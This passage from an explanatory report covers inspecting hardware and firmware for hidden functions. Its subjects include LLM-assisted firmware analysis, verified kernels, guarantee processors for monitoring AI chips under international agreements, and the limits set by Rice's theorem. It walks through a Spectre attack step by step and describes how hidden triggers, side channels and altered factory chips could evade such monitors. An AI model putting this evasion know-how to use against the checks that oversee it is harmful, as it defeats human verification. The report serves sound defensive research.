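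Bishop Fox did not publish what the model's work cost, but it compares several days of a senior researcher's time with a few lightly supervised sessions. The result covers all the software in one product but not the hardware it runs on, since a virtual appliance has no hardware of its own. Decrypting the software only made it available to read, and someone would still have to search it for flaws or hidden functions.

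This kind of success depends on where the manufacturer keeps the decryption key. SonicWall's appliance had to decrypt updates with ordinary software, so everything needed for decryption was in files that an owner could copy. In the firmware image for AMD's Platform Security Processor, the key is encrypted, so a model given only that image would be in the position that Bishop Fox called impossible.

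### Firmware for an undocumented processor

Some firmware is unencrypted but still unreadable because the manufacturer has never documented the processor's instruction set. Aznarez and Borgogno, two researchers at Faraday Security, met this obstacle when they took apart an electronic cigarette with a touchscreen and Bluetooth. Its main chip, from JieLi, uses pi32v2, an instruction set that Ghidra could not read. *No Spec, No Problem* (2026) describes what they did about it.

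They did have a disassembler from the manufacturer's own development tools. It prints the bits of each instruction next to a readable name such as "add", but doesn't explain the rules that connect them. Aznarez and Borgogno built a system that works these rules out from many examples:

1. Ordinary software groups instructions of the same kind and compares their bits. In a group of additions, the bits that never change identify the operation, and the others say which registers it uses.
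2. A language model reads the names and works out what each part of the instruction means.
3. More software finds the exact position of each part. For instance, it collects all the additions that use register 5 and looks for bits that stay the same within that group but differ in groups for other registers.
4. The system writes a description of the processor for Ghidra, reads any error messages, and corrects the description until Ghidra accepts it.

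The two researchers first used language models for every step. The models identified what instructions meant but often gave the wrong bit positions, confidently, even when given the evidence. Ordinary software now does all the counting and uses a model only when the examples allow more than one answer.

The researchers tested the system on MIPS, a well-documented instruction set, so they could check its results. It recovered about 98% of the instructions in the test program, and about 91% of the work required no language model. For pi32v2, the system took about two and a half hours and $25 of computing. The resulting description let Ghidra divide the firmware into functions and translate them into something like source code.

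Damien Cauquil of the security company Quarkslab worked on the same instruction set at about the same time. He also started from the manufacturer's disassembler, but did the work by hand, which took weeks. This is a useful comparison of effort, although the $25 doesn't include the time Aznarez and Borgogno spent building their system. They did not report how closely their description matches Cauquil's, and a description that Ghidra accepts can still be wrong about individual instructions.

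The researchers also had to get the firmware out of the chip without help from a model. They first expected to find it in the separate flash memory, but it was in the main chip, so they built a small circuit to extract it. They could then read the main program of one cheap device, but not the chip's circuits.

The case partly contradicts the argument on Schneier's site, because the models were useful for an instruction set they had probably rarely or never seen in training. It also supports the argument, because the models became reliable only after ordinary software took over the part they did badly. The system does not yet work for instruction sets such as x86, in which a reader can't tell where an instruction ends without decoding it.

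Aznarez and Borgogno next want to work without the manufacturer's disassembler, by running unknown instructions on the chip and observing how the registers and memory change. The Bochum group studied AMD's microcode this way, and a model could probably interpret such tests much faster than people did. But the group could run its tests only because those old processors accepted unsigned microcode.

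### How much of a machine the models have read

All these projects read single programs or looked for flaws in selected places. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) give an idea of how much there is in total. They ran IDA Pro on several pieces of software and counted the lines of source-like code that it produced:

| Software | Lines after decompiling |
|---|---|
| SQLite, a widely used database program | 183,000 |
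| Linux kernel 6.18, standard configuration | 6.5 million |
| Boot firmware of a laptop | 7.1 million |
| BMC firmware, including its Linux kernel and libraries | 8.9 million |

By this measure, a laptop's boot firmware is larger than a standard Linux kernel, though it fits on a small flash chip. Some of its code is probably repeated, because UEFI firmware consists of many separate modules with their own copies of common routines. The faulty network driver in EDK II is a very small part of such an image.

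A model could read all of this cheaply. At ten tokens per line, the laptop's boot firmware comes to 71 million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $350 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Version 11 of the Management Engine has roughly a million instructions, and at 15 tokens each, reading them once would cost about $75. Real analysis would cost several times more, because a model has to reread the same code repeatedly and write down what it finds. Even a hundred times these amounts would be a small expense for a government.

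Published projects appear to have read only a small part of the firmware they examined. Moore's survey of BMC firmware spent about 1.9 billion tokens on unpacking and analysing 282 versions, or just under seven million per version. One full reading of the BMC firmware that Matrosov and Pagani measured would take about 89 million tokens. Moore's models can therefore have read only a small part of a typical large image, unless they did much of the reading in other parts of the project. Reading selectively is sensible when looking for flaws, since an analyst can recognise standard Linux components and skip them. An inspector who wants to know everything the firmware can do would at least have to confirm that those components are unaltered.

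Moore's comparison of eight models showed that one reading would not be enough either. Using several models would help, but they may miss the same things if they learned from similar material. The failure on dnsmasq suggests that an inspector should also ask for specific evidence, such as the origin of every command a program runs.

None of the projects above covered the Management Engine, processor microcode or the firmware of a graphics processor. A government that does not want to rely on Intel's own AI scans could begin with version 11 of the Management Engine, which outsiders have already made readable.

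The firmware of the GPU System Processor in Nvidia's chips is also a suitable target. It is about the size of the programs in BinaryAudit, where the best models of early 2026 missed half of the planted backdoors.

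## Computers built small enough to inspect

Better human or automated reviewers can inspect more of a computer's firmware. Designers can also shrink the trusted computing base until someone can examine all of it. The resulting computers are far too weak to train a large AI model, so some recent proposals would attach a small inspectable part to a large chip that nobody has fully inspected.

### A 1970s processor for measuring warheads

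A treaty that limits nuclear warheads may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead before its owner dismantles it. Gamma radiation can help confirm this, but a full measurement would also reveal how the weapon is built. Laboratories have therefore worked for decades on information barriers, devices that take the measurement but display only a pass or a fail. The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors that it has no hidden switch that would let the host fake a pass.

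Kütt and Glaser (2019) explained in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of work had produced no measuring device that satisfied both sides of an inspection. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. One earlier prototype used Windows XP, and their own first device ran Linux on a modern chip with closed parts. They built their second device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, 1,019 of which act only as resistors. Someone checking one transistor per second would finish in 71 minutes, but would need more than 10,000 years for Nvidia's Rubin.

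Kütt and Glaser gave two reasons for choosing an old processor. A machine with so little speed and memory has hardly any room for a hidden program. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw has stayed undiscovered since. The chip's popularity also helps, because enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors.

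The device compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. A detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. An expansion card measures the pulse, and the 6502 adds one to the count for that energy in one of 256 channels.
3. After 262,144 pulses, which take two to three minutes, the program corrects the energy scale. It uses a known peak from thorium in welding rods around the detector.
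4. The program merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the reference.

The comparison uses a standard statistical formula:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the object's count in bin i and Tᵢ is the reference's count. If the two objects are alike, the counts differ only by chance and the sum stays small. The object passes if the sum is below a limit both sides have agreed on.

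Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources instead of warheads. The reference was cobalt-60, and the false object was the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added. They measured each object 150 times, and the results for the two were clearly distinct. The test shows that a 6502 can do the calculation with a program of about 4,000 bytes, but not that the method would catch a carefully made fake warhead.

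Besides the processor, both sides would have to trust the commercial converter chip that the pulses pass through, the ready-made module that supplies the detector's high voltage, and the Apple's own memory chips and built-in software. Kütt and Glaser suggest building the voltage supply from separate parts and designing an even simpler computer around the 6502. They are also considering punched cards for the program, so that inspectors could see every bit.

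The argument from age works only if the chip is as old as it looks. A manufacturer still produces the 6502, and silicon of the same size could hold about 25 million logic cells at the density of the 28 nm chip the Bochum and Louvain researchers examined. Someone could therefore hide a powerful modern processor in a package labelled as a 6502. Kütt and Glaser plan to compare the chip with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or to establish where and when it was made. The comparison is at least manageable, because the correct circuit is public and has only a few thousand transistors.

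### Precursor

The 6502 is powerful enough for a task that reduces to twelve numbers. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, wanted a device that could also handle private conversations. He had helped build an open-source laptop and found that no modern computer could start without several closed firmware blobs.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang argued in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his blog, Bunnie Studios, that publishing a chip's design would not be enough to make it trustworthy. Software users can compare digital fingerprints to check that their copy matches the one experts reviewed. Hardware has no such fingerprint, and couriers, customs officials or warehouse workers can alter a device after it leaves the factory. Huang concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware" unless someone can check the particular device.

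He responded by building a device with few functions and simple parts. He designed it for text and voice chat, login codes and digital currency, with no web browser or app store. Its keyboard consists of switches and wires, so the owner can inspect it by holding it up to a light. The transistors in its black-and-white display are large enough to see with a USB microscope. The pocket-sized device, which he announced in *Precursor* (bunnie, 2020), has about as much computing power as a Nintendo DS, a games console from 2004.

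Precursor uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) instead of a fixed processor. An FPGA is a chip with a regular grid of logic blocks that the owner configures by loading a file. The owner compiles this file from an open processor design and can include a random number that changes where each part of the design is placed on the chip. Someone who altered a few blocks in the factory could not know whether those blocks would later handle an encryption key or nothing important. An attack that worked for every arrangement would need much more circuitry, and Huang expects this to enlarge the chip enough to show on an X-ray.

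The FPGA itself is a closed product from Xilinx. Random placement doesn't protect against changes to the chip's fixed parts, such as the circuits that load the configuration file.

### Infrared inspection and the Baochip-1x

Ordinary X-ray machines show the size of a chip but very little of its circuitry. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap method that shows more. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors are still somewhat sensitive to those wavelengths. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the back of a chip with two infrared LEDs, and photographed the lowest layer of wiring through the silicon.

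The chip stays on its circuit board during inspection and still works afterwards. An owner can examine the chip they will use, instead of destroying a sample and assuming the others match. The method works only for packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, but these are common in phones.

Each pixel in his best images covers about 1.1 micrometres, close to the limit for this wavelength, while a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. An inspector can count memory blocks and recognise large units but can't identify individual gates or see changes to the silicon's doping.

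Huang proposes closing this gap with self-tests that combine much of the chip's internal state into a checksum. An attacker who altered some gates would have to add circuitry that fakes the correct checksum. The more state the checksum includes, the larger this circuitry has to be, until it shows up in an infrared image. He estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm. The estimate is rough and assumes that the attacker cannot scatter the extra gates among the existing ones.

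Huang's newest chip comes in a package designed for infrared inspection. Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x*, from March 2026, describes it as a 22 nm chip with a 350 MHz main core, four faster cores for input and output, and 2 MiB of working memory. He has published the design of every part that he says can compute on data. The internal bus, part of the USB interface and the analog circuits remain closed.

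He compares these closed parts to wires, because the data that come out should match the data that went in. He admits that checking for a match cannot definitively rule out a backdoor. The bus is especially suspect because it carries data between the cores and other parts of the chip, and an altered bus could behave correctly until it received a secret trigger.

Huang could afford to make the chip only because he used spare space on a design by another company, Crossbar. Crossbar chose a closed Arm core for its own version of the same silicon, so the owner of a Baochip-1x must also trust the mechanism that selects the active core. Commercial interest has been modest so far. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* lists $37,038 in funding for the first development board.

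Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) applies infrared images to the danger of hidden memory in a chip. A computer can overwrite all its known memory before loading trusted software, so that no foreign program survives there. But a designer could add a few kilobytes of memory that respond only after a program sends a secret sequence to a register. Trying every address would not reveal this memory, and adding it would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use.

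According to Huang, even a home-built infrared setup would show such a block, and the owner can compare the number of blocks with the published design. The images also show the columns within a block but not the individual rows, so an attacker who could customise the factory's memory circuits might add a row unnoticed. Huang puts the odds of detecting an added row at about even, though he thinks detection is probable at 22 nm. A hidden row would hold at most a few dozen bytes, enough for an encryption key but not for much of a program.

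### Proofs from programs to gates

Infrared images limit how much circuitry someone can hide in a chip, but they don't show whether its visible circuits and programs do what they should. Researchers can use machine-checked proof to show that. They write down exactly what a program or circuit should do, describe the machine it runs on, and prove that every possible run meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

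A tester has almost no chance of guessing a secret 64-bit trigger, but a proof that rules out forbidden behaviour must cover all 2^64 values, so no valid proof can exist if any of them causes it. Proofs about different layers can also be combined. If one theorem states that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program and another that a processor carries out its instructions correctly, together they imply that compiled programs behave as written on that processor.

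Computational Logic, a company in Texas, completed the first stack of this kind in 1989. It included a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, an assembler with linking and loading tools, and a processor called FM8502. According to a history published by the University of Texas at Austin, no manufacturer could have made the FM8502 because its design ignored practical limits such as how many gates one gate can drive.

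Two years later, the company designed and verified the FM9001, which a factory did produce. One of its researchers adapted the stack's assembler to this chip and proved it correct again. Another wrote a program for Nim, a simple strategy game, and reported that the chip, the assembler and the program each worked the first time without conventional testing. The company had also verified a small operating system kernel, but a project summary from the University of Texas at Austin calls it only "closely related" to the stack.

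The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which a group in Australia completed in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for tools and methods that others could reuse. The original proof covered only the C code. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some Arm processors, so people using seL4 on those processors no longer had to trust the compiler.

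*Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw et al., 2019) joined a verified compiler to a simple processor called Silver. Its correctness theorem also covers the compiler running on Silver. A compiler with Thompson's hidden rules could not satisfy this theorem, because the programs it produced would not always behave as their source code specifies.

Erbsen and colleagues did a similar project in 2021 for a light switched on and off over a network. They proved a single theorem about the application, its device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor. Both groups ran their systems on FPGAs.

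### An operating system proved with AI agents

The number of specialists willing to spend years on a kernel has always limited this method. In 2026, M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT had AI agents write most of a proof for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), reports that the work took 102 days, including developing the underlying method.

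The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Its proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof, because the proof checker accepts only valid steps. People still have to read the theorem and the description of the hardware, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would be useless.

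Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so an error in the compiler cannot invalidate it. The theorem also covers eight cores running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment. In one example, a user types a command to print "hello world", and anything the system prints in response must be those words or one of several listed error messages.

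The two researchers planned the agents' proof in detail and helped design its intermediate steps. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

If both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent about 200 person-days, less than one person-year. That is much less than seL4 took, though the comparison isn't exact, because they could build on tools that did not exist in 2009 and the two theorems cover different things. Still, xv6's developers had not written it with a proof in mind, which suggests that AI agents could also help verify other existing systems of this size.

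The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever respond or that it will keep one program from learning another's secrets, and both properties matter to an inspector. Scale also remains an obstacle, because the full Linux source is about 6,500 times as long as the xv6 kernel.

The projects stop at different layers:

| Project | Lowest layer the proof covers | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
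| Computational Logic, 1989 | Gate-level design of the FM8502 | Any physical version of the design |
| seL4, 2009 | C source code | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware |
| Lööw and colleagues, 2019 | Silver's design in Verilog, a hardware description language | Tools that configure the FPGA, and the FPGA |
| Erbsen and colleagues, 2021 | Processor design in Kami, a language for hardware proofs | Translation to an FPGA configuration, and the FPGA |
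| Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026 | Compiled bytes running on a model of RISC-V hardware | Whether any real processor and its devices match the model |

The last gap matters in practice. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the model adopted by RISC-V International, the organisation behind the instruction set, and found a bug in it. They also had to write their own models of shared memory and devices. Other researchers are working on the connection to real circuits. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) uses one description of the instruction set for proofs about both compilers and hardware. Its hardware example so far is an arithmetic unit, and a complete real-world processor is future work.

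Even a proof that extended down to the gates would apply only to the design. Checking that a factory built that design would still require physically examining the chip, which identical-looking cells and altered doping make harder.

### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Nobody is likely to verify or photograph every part of a current AI chip soon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling the chip's surroundings instead, so that rival states can check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work. In the proposed design, a tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip and a small guarantee processor, which has access to the data and instructions that enter and leave.

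The guarantee processor would be open source so that every party could examine it. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for the security hardware that stores keys and checks software at start-up. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes OpenTitan as a free foundation for trustworthy hardware in products from cars to medical implants. Either design would need substantial additions to monitor an AI chip.

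How small the guarantee processor can be depends on what it has to do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says it would be useful if the processor could repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so one unit's proportional share would be about a billion, some 250,000 times as many as in a 6502. A processor that only counts operations and checks signatures could be far smaller. A processor that can check more of the AI chip's work is therefore harder to inspect.

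The two authors call their preferred arrangement an interlock because nothing can reach the AI chip except through it. Everything else about the chip can remain a black box. They see this as an advantage, since manufacturers would have to disclose less and the same interlock could work with different chips. In his Bunnie Studios essay, Huang had argued that open security chips such as OpenTitan are not enough by themselves, because other components may contain backdoors. The interlock partly addresses this objection because it is meant to restrict an untrusted component.

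### What the small part can establish

The interlock gives the strongest assurance about communication. It can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips can read it, and block contact with all other chips. A hidden function in the AI chip then couldn't send readable data to the chip's maker or receive an openly transmitted shutdown command. This would have addressed much of China's stated concern about the H20. But the interlock would not detect a command an attacker hid in ordinary data, for example as a secret pattern in the input to an AI model.

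Guarantee processors can also support limited claims about the work done. For example, those on many chips could exchange authenticated records and confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without having to reveal the exact number or anything about the model's design.

The guarantee processor could check the AI chip's calculations by repeating a random sample of its steps. If a fraction f of the chip's steps are false and the processor repeats k steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one step in a billion is false, a 95% chance of catching one requires about three billion checks. Sampling can therefore detect widespread falsification, but it would almost certainly miss a planted function that activates only on a rare trigger.

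These checks limit what the AI chip can exchange with the outside world and provide evidence about what it has done. None of them can establish everything the chip is able to do, which is the aim of full inspection.

The interlock's position also affects what it can monitor. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place because a third party could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. Such a card handles up to 100 gigabytes per second, while an Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 900 with other GPUs over direct links and about 3,000 with its own memory. An interlock in the network card would not monitor those exchanges as they happen, so it would in effect treat a group of GPUs as one black box. It could request a copy of a GPU's memory, but the copy would pass through other components that a sophisticated attacker might have altered.

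### Speed, side channels and the factory

Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all traffic on the direct links between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic with its memory would take about 11%. They guess that developers would accept an overhead of 1 to 2% in ordinary use and 5% if regulations required it. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the overhead, and the interlock could authenticate only a random part of the traffic.

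A processor can also leak its secret keys through side channels, such as the time its operations take or the power it uses. Petrie and Aarne would use encryption circuits designed to leak less than software does, and rely on the enclosure to keep measuring equipment away. But the enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which makes it harder to seal. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break into the best current enclosures, at a cost that is difficult to estimate. Protecting the guarantee processor's keys does not by itself prevent the AI chip from sending signals through its own power use.

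For parties that distrust each other, the most serious objection is that some factory has to make the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest three remedies. Inspectors could compare randomly chosen chips with the published design, as in the four-chip study. Designers could use an FPGA and vary its configuration, as Huang does. Or the device could contain guarantee processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

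Random samples can miss a small number of altered chips, but if a device combined all these measures, an attacker would have to defeat every one. The majority vote is attractive for rival states because each could supply one of the processors. The vote-counting circuit would still need to be simple enough for everyone to inspect, and so would the enclosure's tamper sensors, since they could permanently disable an expensive chip. All inspection has to happen before anyone seals the enclosure, because the seal also keeps inspectors out.

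In April 2025 the two authors wanted the system to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that new AI chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, or until between about the end of 2028 and early 2033 if a manufacturer had started that month. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find the added parts easier to disconnect.

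### Checks outside the chip

A broader proposal does not depend on any one device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the AI chips, which record what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which intercept data between chips and allow inspectors to compare it with the declared work.
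3. Analog sensors, which measure quantities such as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence work by each state.

The layer inside the chips offers the most detailed view, but it requires trust in the chips' makers. The taps and sensors require less of that trust because inspectors could choose and examine the devices themselves. Some versions would also fit existing data centres. Baker and colleagues count guarantee processors among the network taps.

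A data centre can't do large calculations without electricity, so inspectors could use power measurements to estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared work accounts for it. They would then repeat parts of the declared work on a separate cluster and compare the results. A developer who secretly trained another model would have to explain the additional power use or make the declared work look larger than it was.

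The separate cluster probably needs AI chips that nobody has fully inspected, which brings back part of the original problem. If these chips came from the same maker as the ones under inspection, both might contain the same hidden function. But the cluster can be small, and both sides can guard it and keep it disconnected from other networks. It only has to reproduce a result, so a function that secretly sends data elsewhere would do little harm there.

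Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. One of their open problems is how to check automatically whether a scanned chip matches its design. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner and don't require inspecting hardware, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

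The layers are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their misses were independent, only one in eight violations would get past all three. This calculation fails if one attack defeats several layers together. A factory could do this by secretly altering both the AI chips and the processors in the network taps, but those changes would not affect a power meter of older design or stop an employee from reporting the violation.

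## What blocked inspection in each case, and whether better analysis would remove it

Guarantee processors and power meters are substitutes for inspecting a whole machine. Whether rival states will always need such substitutes depends on what stopped earlier inspectors. A much better analyst would have helped in only some of those cases.

### Ten cases and five requirements

The table compares ten cases with the five requirements for a full inspection. Each entry gives the main obstacle:

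- Analysis: a better analyst, human or machine, could remove the obstacle.
- Access: the inspector needs a key, a document, the maker's cooperation or an exploitable flaw.
- Measurement: the inspector has to examine the hardware physically.
- None: there was no serious obstacle.

| Case | Getting the material out | Decoding it | Understanding it | Keeping up with changes | Matching the copy to the machine |
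|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Platform Security Processor on the Gigabyte board | Access | Access | Not reached | Access | Access |
| Intel's Management Engine, version 11 | Access | Analysis | Analysis | Access | Access |
| Intel's Goldmont microcode | Access | Analysis | Analysis | Access | Access |
| AMD's K8 microcode | Measurement | Analysis | Analysis | Analysis | Measurement |
| AMI's BMC firmware | None | None | Analysis | Analysis | Access |
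| Four chips compared with their layouts | Measurement | Access | Analysis | None | Measurement |
| Huawei's 4G base station | Access | None | Analysis | Analysis | Access |
| Nvidia's H20 | Measurement | Access | Analysis | Access | Measurement |
| EDK II boot firmware | None | None | Analysis | Access | Access |
| The 6502 radiation device | None | None | None | None | Measurement |

These labels are judgements, and several cases had more than one obstacle. The H20's row is a forecast because nobody has published a physical inspection of that chip.

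Better analysis would help most with understanding the material, where a lack of analysis is the main obstacle in eight of the ten cases. It is never the main obstacle to extracting the material or to matching the copy to the machine. For example, AMD's boot loader is encrypted, so analyzing it faster would still reveal nothing.

Analysis and access overlap, because a good analyst can find a flaw that provides access. Ermolov and Goryachy got into the Management Engine this way, and Google's team got into AMD's microcode. A much better analyst would presumably find more such flaws, which attackers could also use. But manufacturers can use the same analysts to find and repair the flaws first, and Intel already scans its firmware with AI.

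Better analysis can also partly make up for poor measurements. Better software found altered cells that the first team had missed in the same microscope images, but it could not distinguish cells whose visible connections match exactly. Dorschel and colleagues claim this only for the images they had, and note that a microscope method that shows doping could distinguish some of these cells, which would require new measurements.

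### The case for full coverage

No one appears to have published a general argument that an analyst could inspect a whole modern machine. Such an argument would start from the fact that every machine has a finite number of parts. If a program had the netlist for Nvidia's Rubin and checked a million transistors per second, it would check all 336 billion in about four days.

The best reply is that a list of parts doesn't describe what they can do together. Two results are relevant here, one about programs in general and one about the number of states a memory can have.

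### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1951, is about what programs do rather than how their code looks. It states that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Suppose someone had a tool that could always tell whether a program will ever send out a secret key. The tool could then also decide whether any given program, P, ever finishes:

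1. The user writes a new program that runs P in isolation, so that P itself cannot send anything, and then sends out the key.
2. The new program sends out the key only if P finishes.
3. The tool's answer about the new program therefore also answers the question about P.

Alan Turing had already proved that no method can decide for every program whether it finishes. For any proposed method, someone can write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The tool for detecting leaked keys therefore can't exist either.

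The theorem still allows an inspector to prove something about one particular program, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for the xv6 kernel. An inspector can also use a tool that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that rejects some harmless programs to be sure of rejecting all harmful ones. Parties who distrust each other could agree to run only software that comes with a proof.

The theorem also assumes machines with unlimited memory, but real ones have a fixed amount. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input can be in only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to one, it repeats the same sequence forever. With enough time, an inspector could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. Outside inputs add more possibilities at each step, but the number of states stays finite.

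### The states of one kilobyte

This method takes too long. One kilobyte of memory has 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A tester who tried a billion states per second would need more than 10^2449 years to try them all.

Testing in parallel hardly helps, since a billion billion testers would reduce the exponent only from 2449 to 2431. Adding a second kilobyte of memory would square the number of states. The Apple IIe in the radiation device has many times more memory than one kilobyte, and a modern server has hundreds of millions of times more.

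Most of these states may never occur, and many differ only in data that do not affect what the machine does next. But someone has to study the program and the circuits to find out which states are irrelevant, because testing can't show this.

A proof can cover many states at once. Suppose a program refuses every request for a memory address above a certain limit. A tester would have to try all 2^64 addresses to confirm this, but a proof needs only two cases, addresses above the limit and all others. A machine's finiteness therefore helps an analyst who can write proofs but hardly helps one who can only run tests.

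### Repetition, parallel work and reuse

Repetition in chip designs also supports the case for full coverage. Much of a chip is repeated memory, and designers assemble the rest largely from standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a cell library typically contains only a few hundred types. People checked the group's model of each type by hand and had to correct fewer than 10%. Other inspectors can reuse the models for any chip built from the same library, so this part of the work does not grow with the number of chips.

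Reusing an analysis works even better for software. Once someone has understood a version of the Management Engine's firmware, their findings apply to every copy with the same bytes, and a cryptographic hash is enough to identify those copies.

Inspectors can also divide the work among many analysts, and the price of analysis is falling. AI models can already read firmware cheaply, and AI agents have greatly reduced the human work of proving a small kernel correct. If these trends continue, a government could pay to have all the firmware in a server read several times.

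Repeated circuits are identical in the design but may differ in the silicon, so somebody still has to check each copy. The price of AI analysis has fallen quickly, but there is no sign that microscope time or expert review of the findings is getting cheaper as quickly.

Analysts who divide the work can miss flaws that arise only from a combination of parts. The AMI flaw of 2025 needed both a script and a web server, and neither looked wrong by itself. A machine with 100 components has 4,950 pairs to check and 161,700 groups of three.

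Most combinations are harmless because the components cannot affect each other. An analyst can find the ones that matter by mapping the connections, as Fiedler and colleagues did for the memory of an NXP chip. But the map must include every kind of connection, and two of the best-known hardware vulnerabilities depended on kinds that were missing from the usual descriptions.

### Spectre

The first of these vulnerabilities, Spectre, became public in January 2018. It exploits the guesses that processors have made since the 1990s to save time. When a program has to check a condition, the processor guesses the outcome and continues on that basis. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path.

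A typical attack works as follows:

1. A program checks whether a number from the attacker is a valid position in a list, and reads that position only if it is.
2. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
3. The attacker sends a number that points to a secret outside the list. Before the check is complete, the processor reads the secret.
4. The next instruction uses the secret byte to choose one of 256 places in memory and reads it. The processor keeps a copy of that place in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
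5. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the copy stays in the cache.
6. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports using this method to read the entire memory of a test program, including its secrets. It also shows that web page programs written in JavaScript could break through the barrier that browsers put around them.

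An inspector could have read every layer involved in Spectre without finding an error. The program contains the right check, the processor's manual gives the right result for each instruction, and the cache works as its designers intended. *SoK* (2021), a survey of defences against Spectre, explains that when the processor guesses wrongly, it erases the effects a programmer can see but leaves changes in the cache. An inspector would find the leak only by considering the program, the processor's guesses and the timing of the cache together.

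A better analyst could probably have discovered Spectre from existing knowledge. Textbooks described both caches and how processors guess which instructions to run next, and cryptographers already knew that cache timing can reveal secrets. *SoK* discusses formal models that include these guesses, so researchers can now prove that a program is safe under such a model. The proofs still depend on a correct description of how the processor guesses, which its maker may not publish.

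### Rowhammer

Researchers disclosed the other vulnerability, Rowhammer, in 2014. It affects main memory. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the chip renews it at regular intervals. To read a cell, the chip must activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows.

*JENGA* (2026), a paper on attacks against Rowhammer defences, describes a threshold for each memory row, the largest number of activations between two refreshes that causes no errors. If a program exceeds this threshold, bits in neighbouring rows may change. A program can therefore alter another program's data just by repeatedly reading its own memory.

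Each instruction in such a program is legal, and the memory's logic diagram contains no connection between the two rows. The effect occurs because the rows are physically close. It also undermines a verified operating system, because proofs normally assume that memory keeps what a program wrote there, and a proof that is still valid would no longer describe the machine if that assumption failed.

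Rowhammer is harder than Spectre to discover by reading. According to *JENGA*, usually only some cells are vulnerable under the same conditions. An inspector therefore can't learn from the design which bits will change in a particular memory module, and has to measure that module. The problem gets worse as cells shrink and hold less charge. Researchers have since found two related effects, RowPress and ColumnDisturb.

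Once researchers know about an effect, they can add it to their models and tests. This is true of Spectre and Rowhammer, but nobody knows how many such effects remain undiscovered. An inspector can claim to have covered every known way the parts affect each other, which is less than a complete inspection.

### The analyst's own machine

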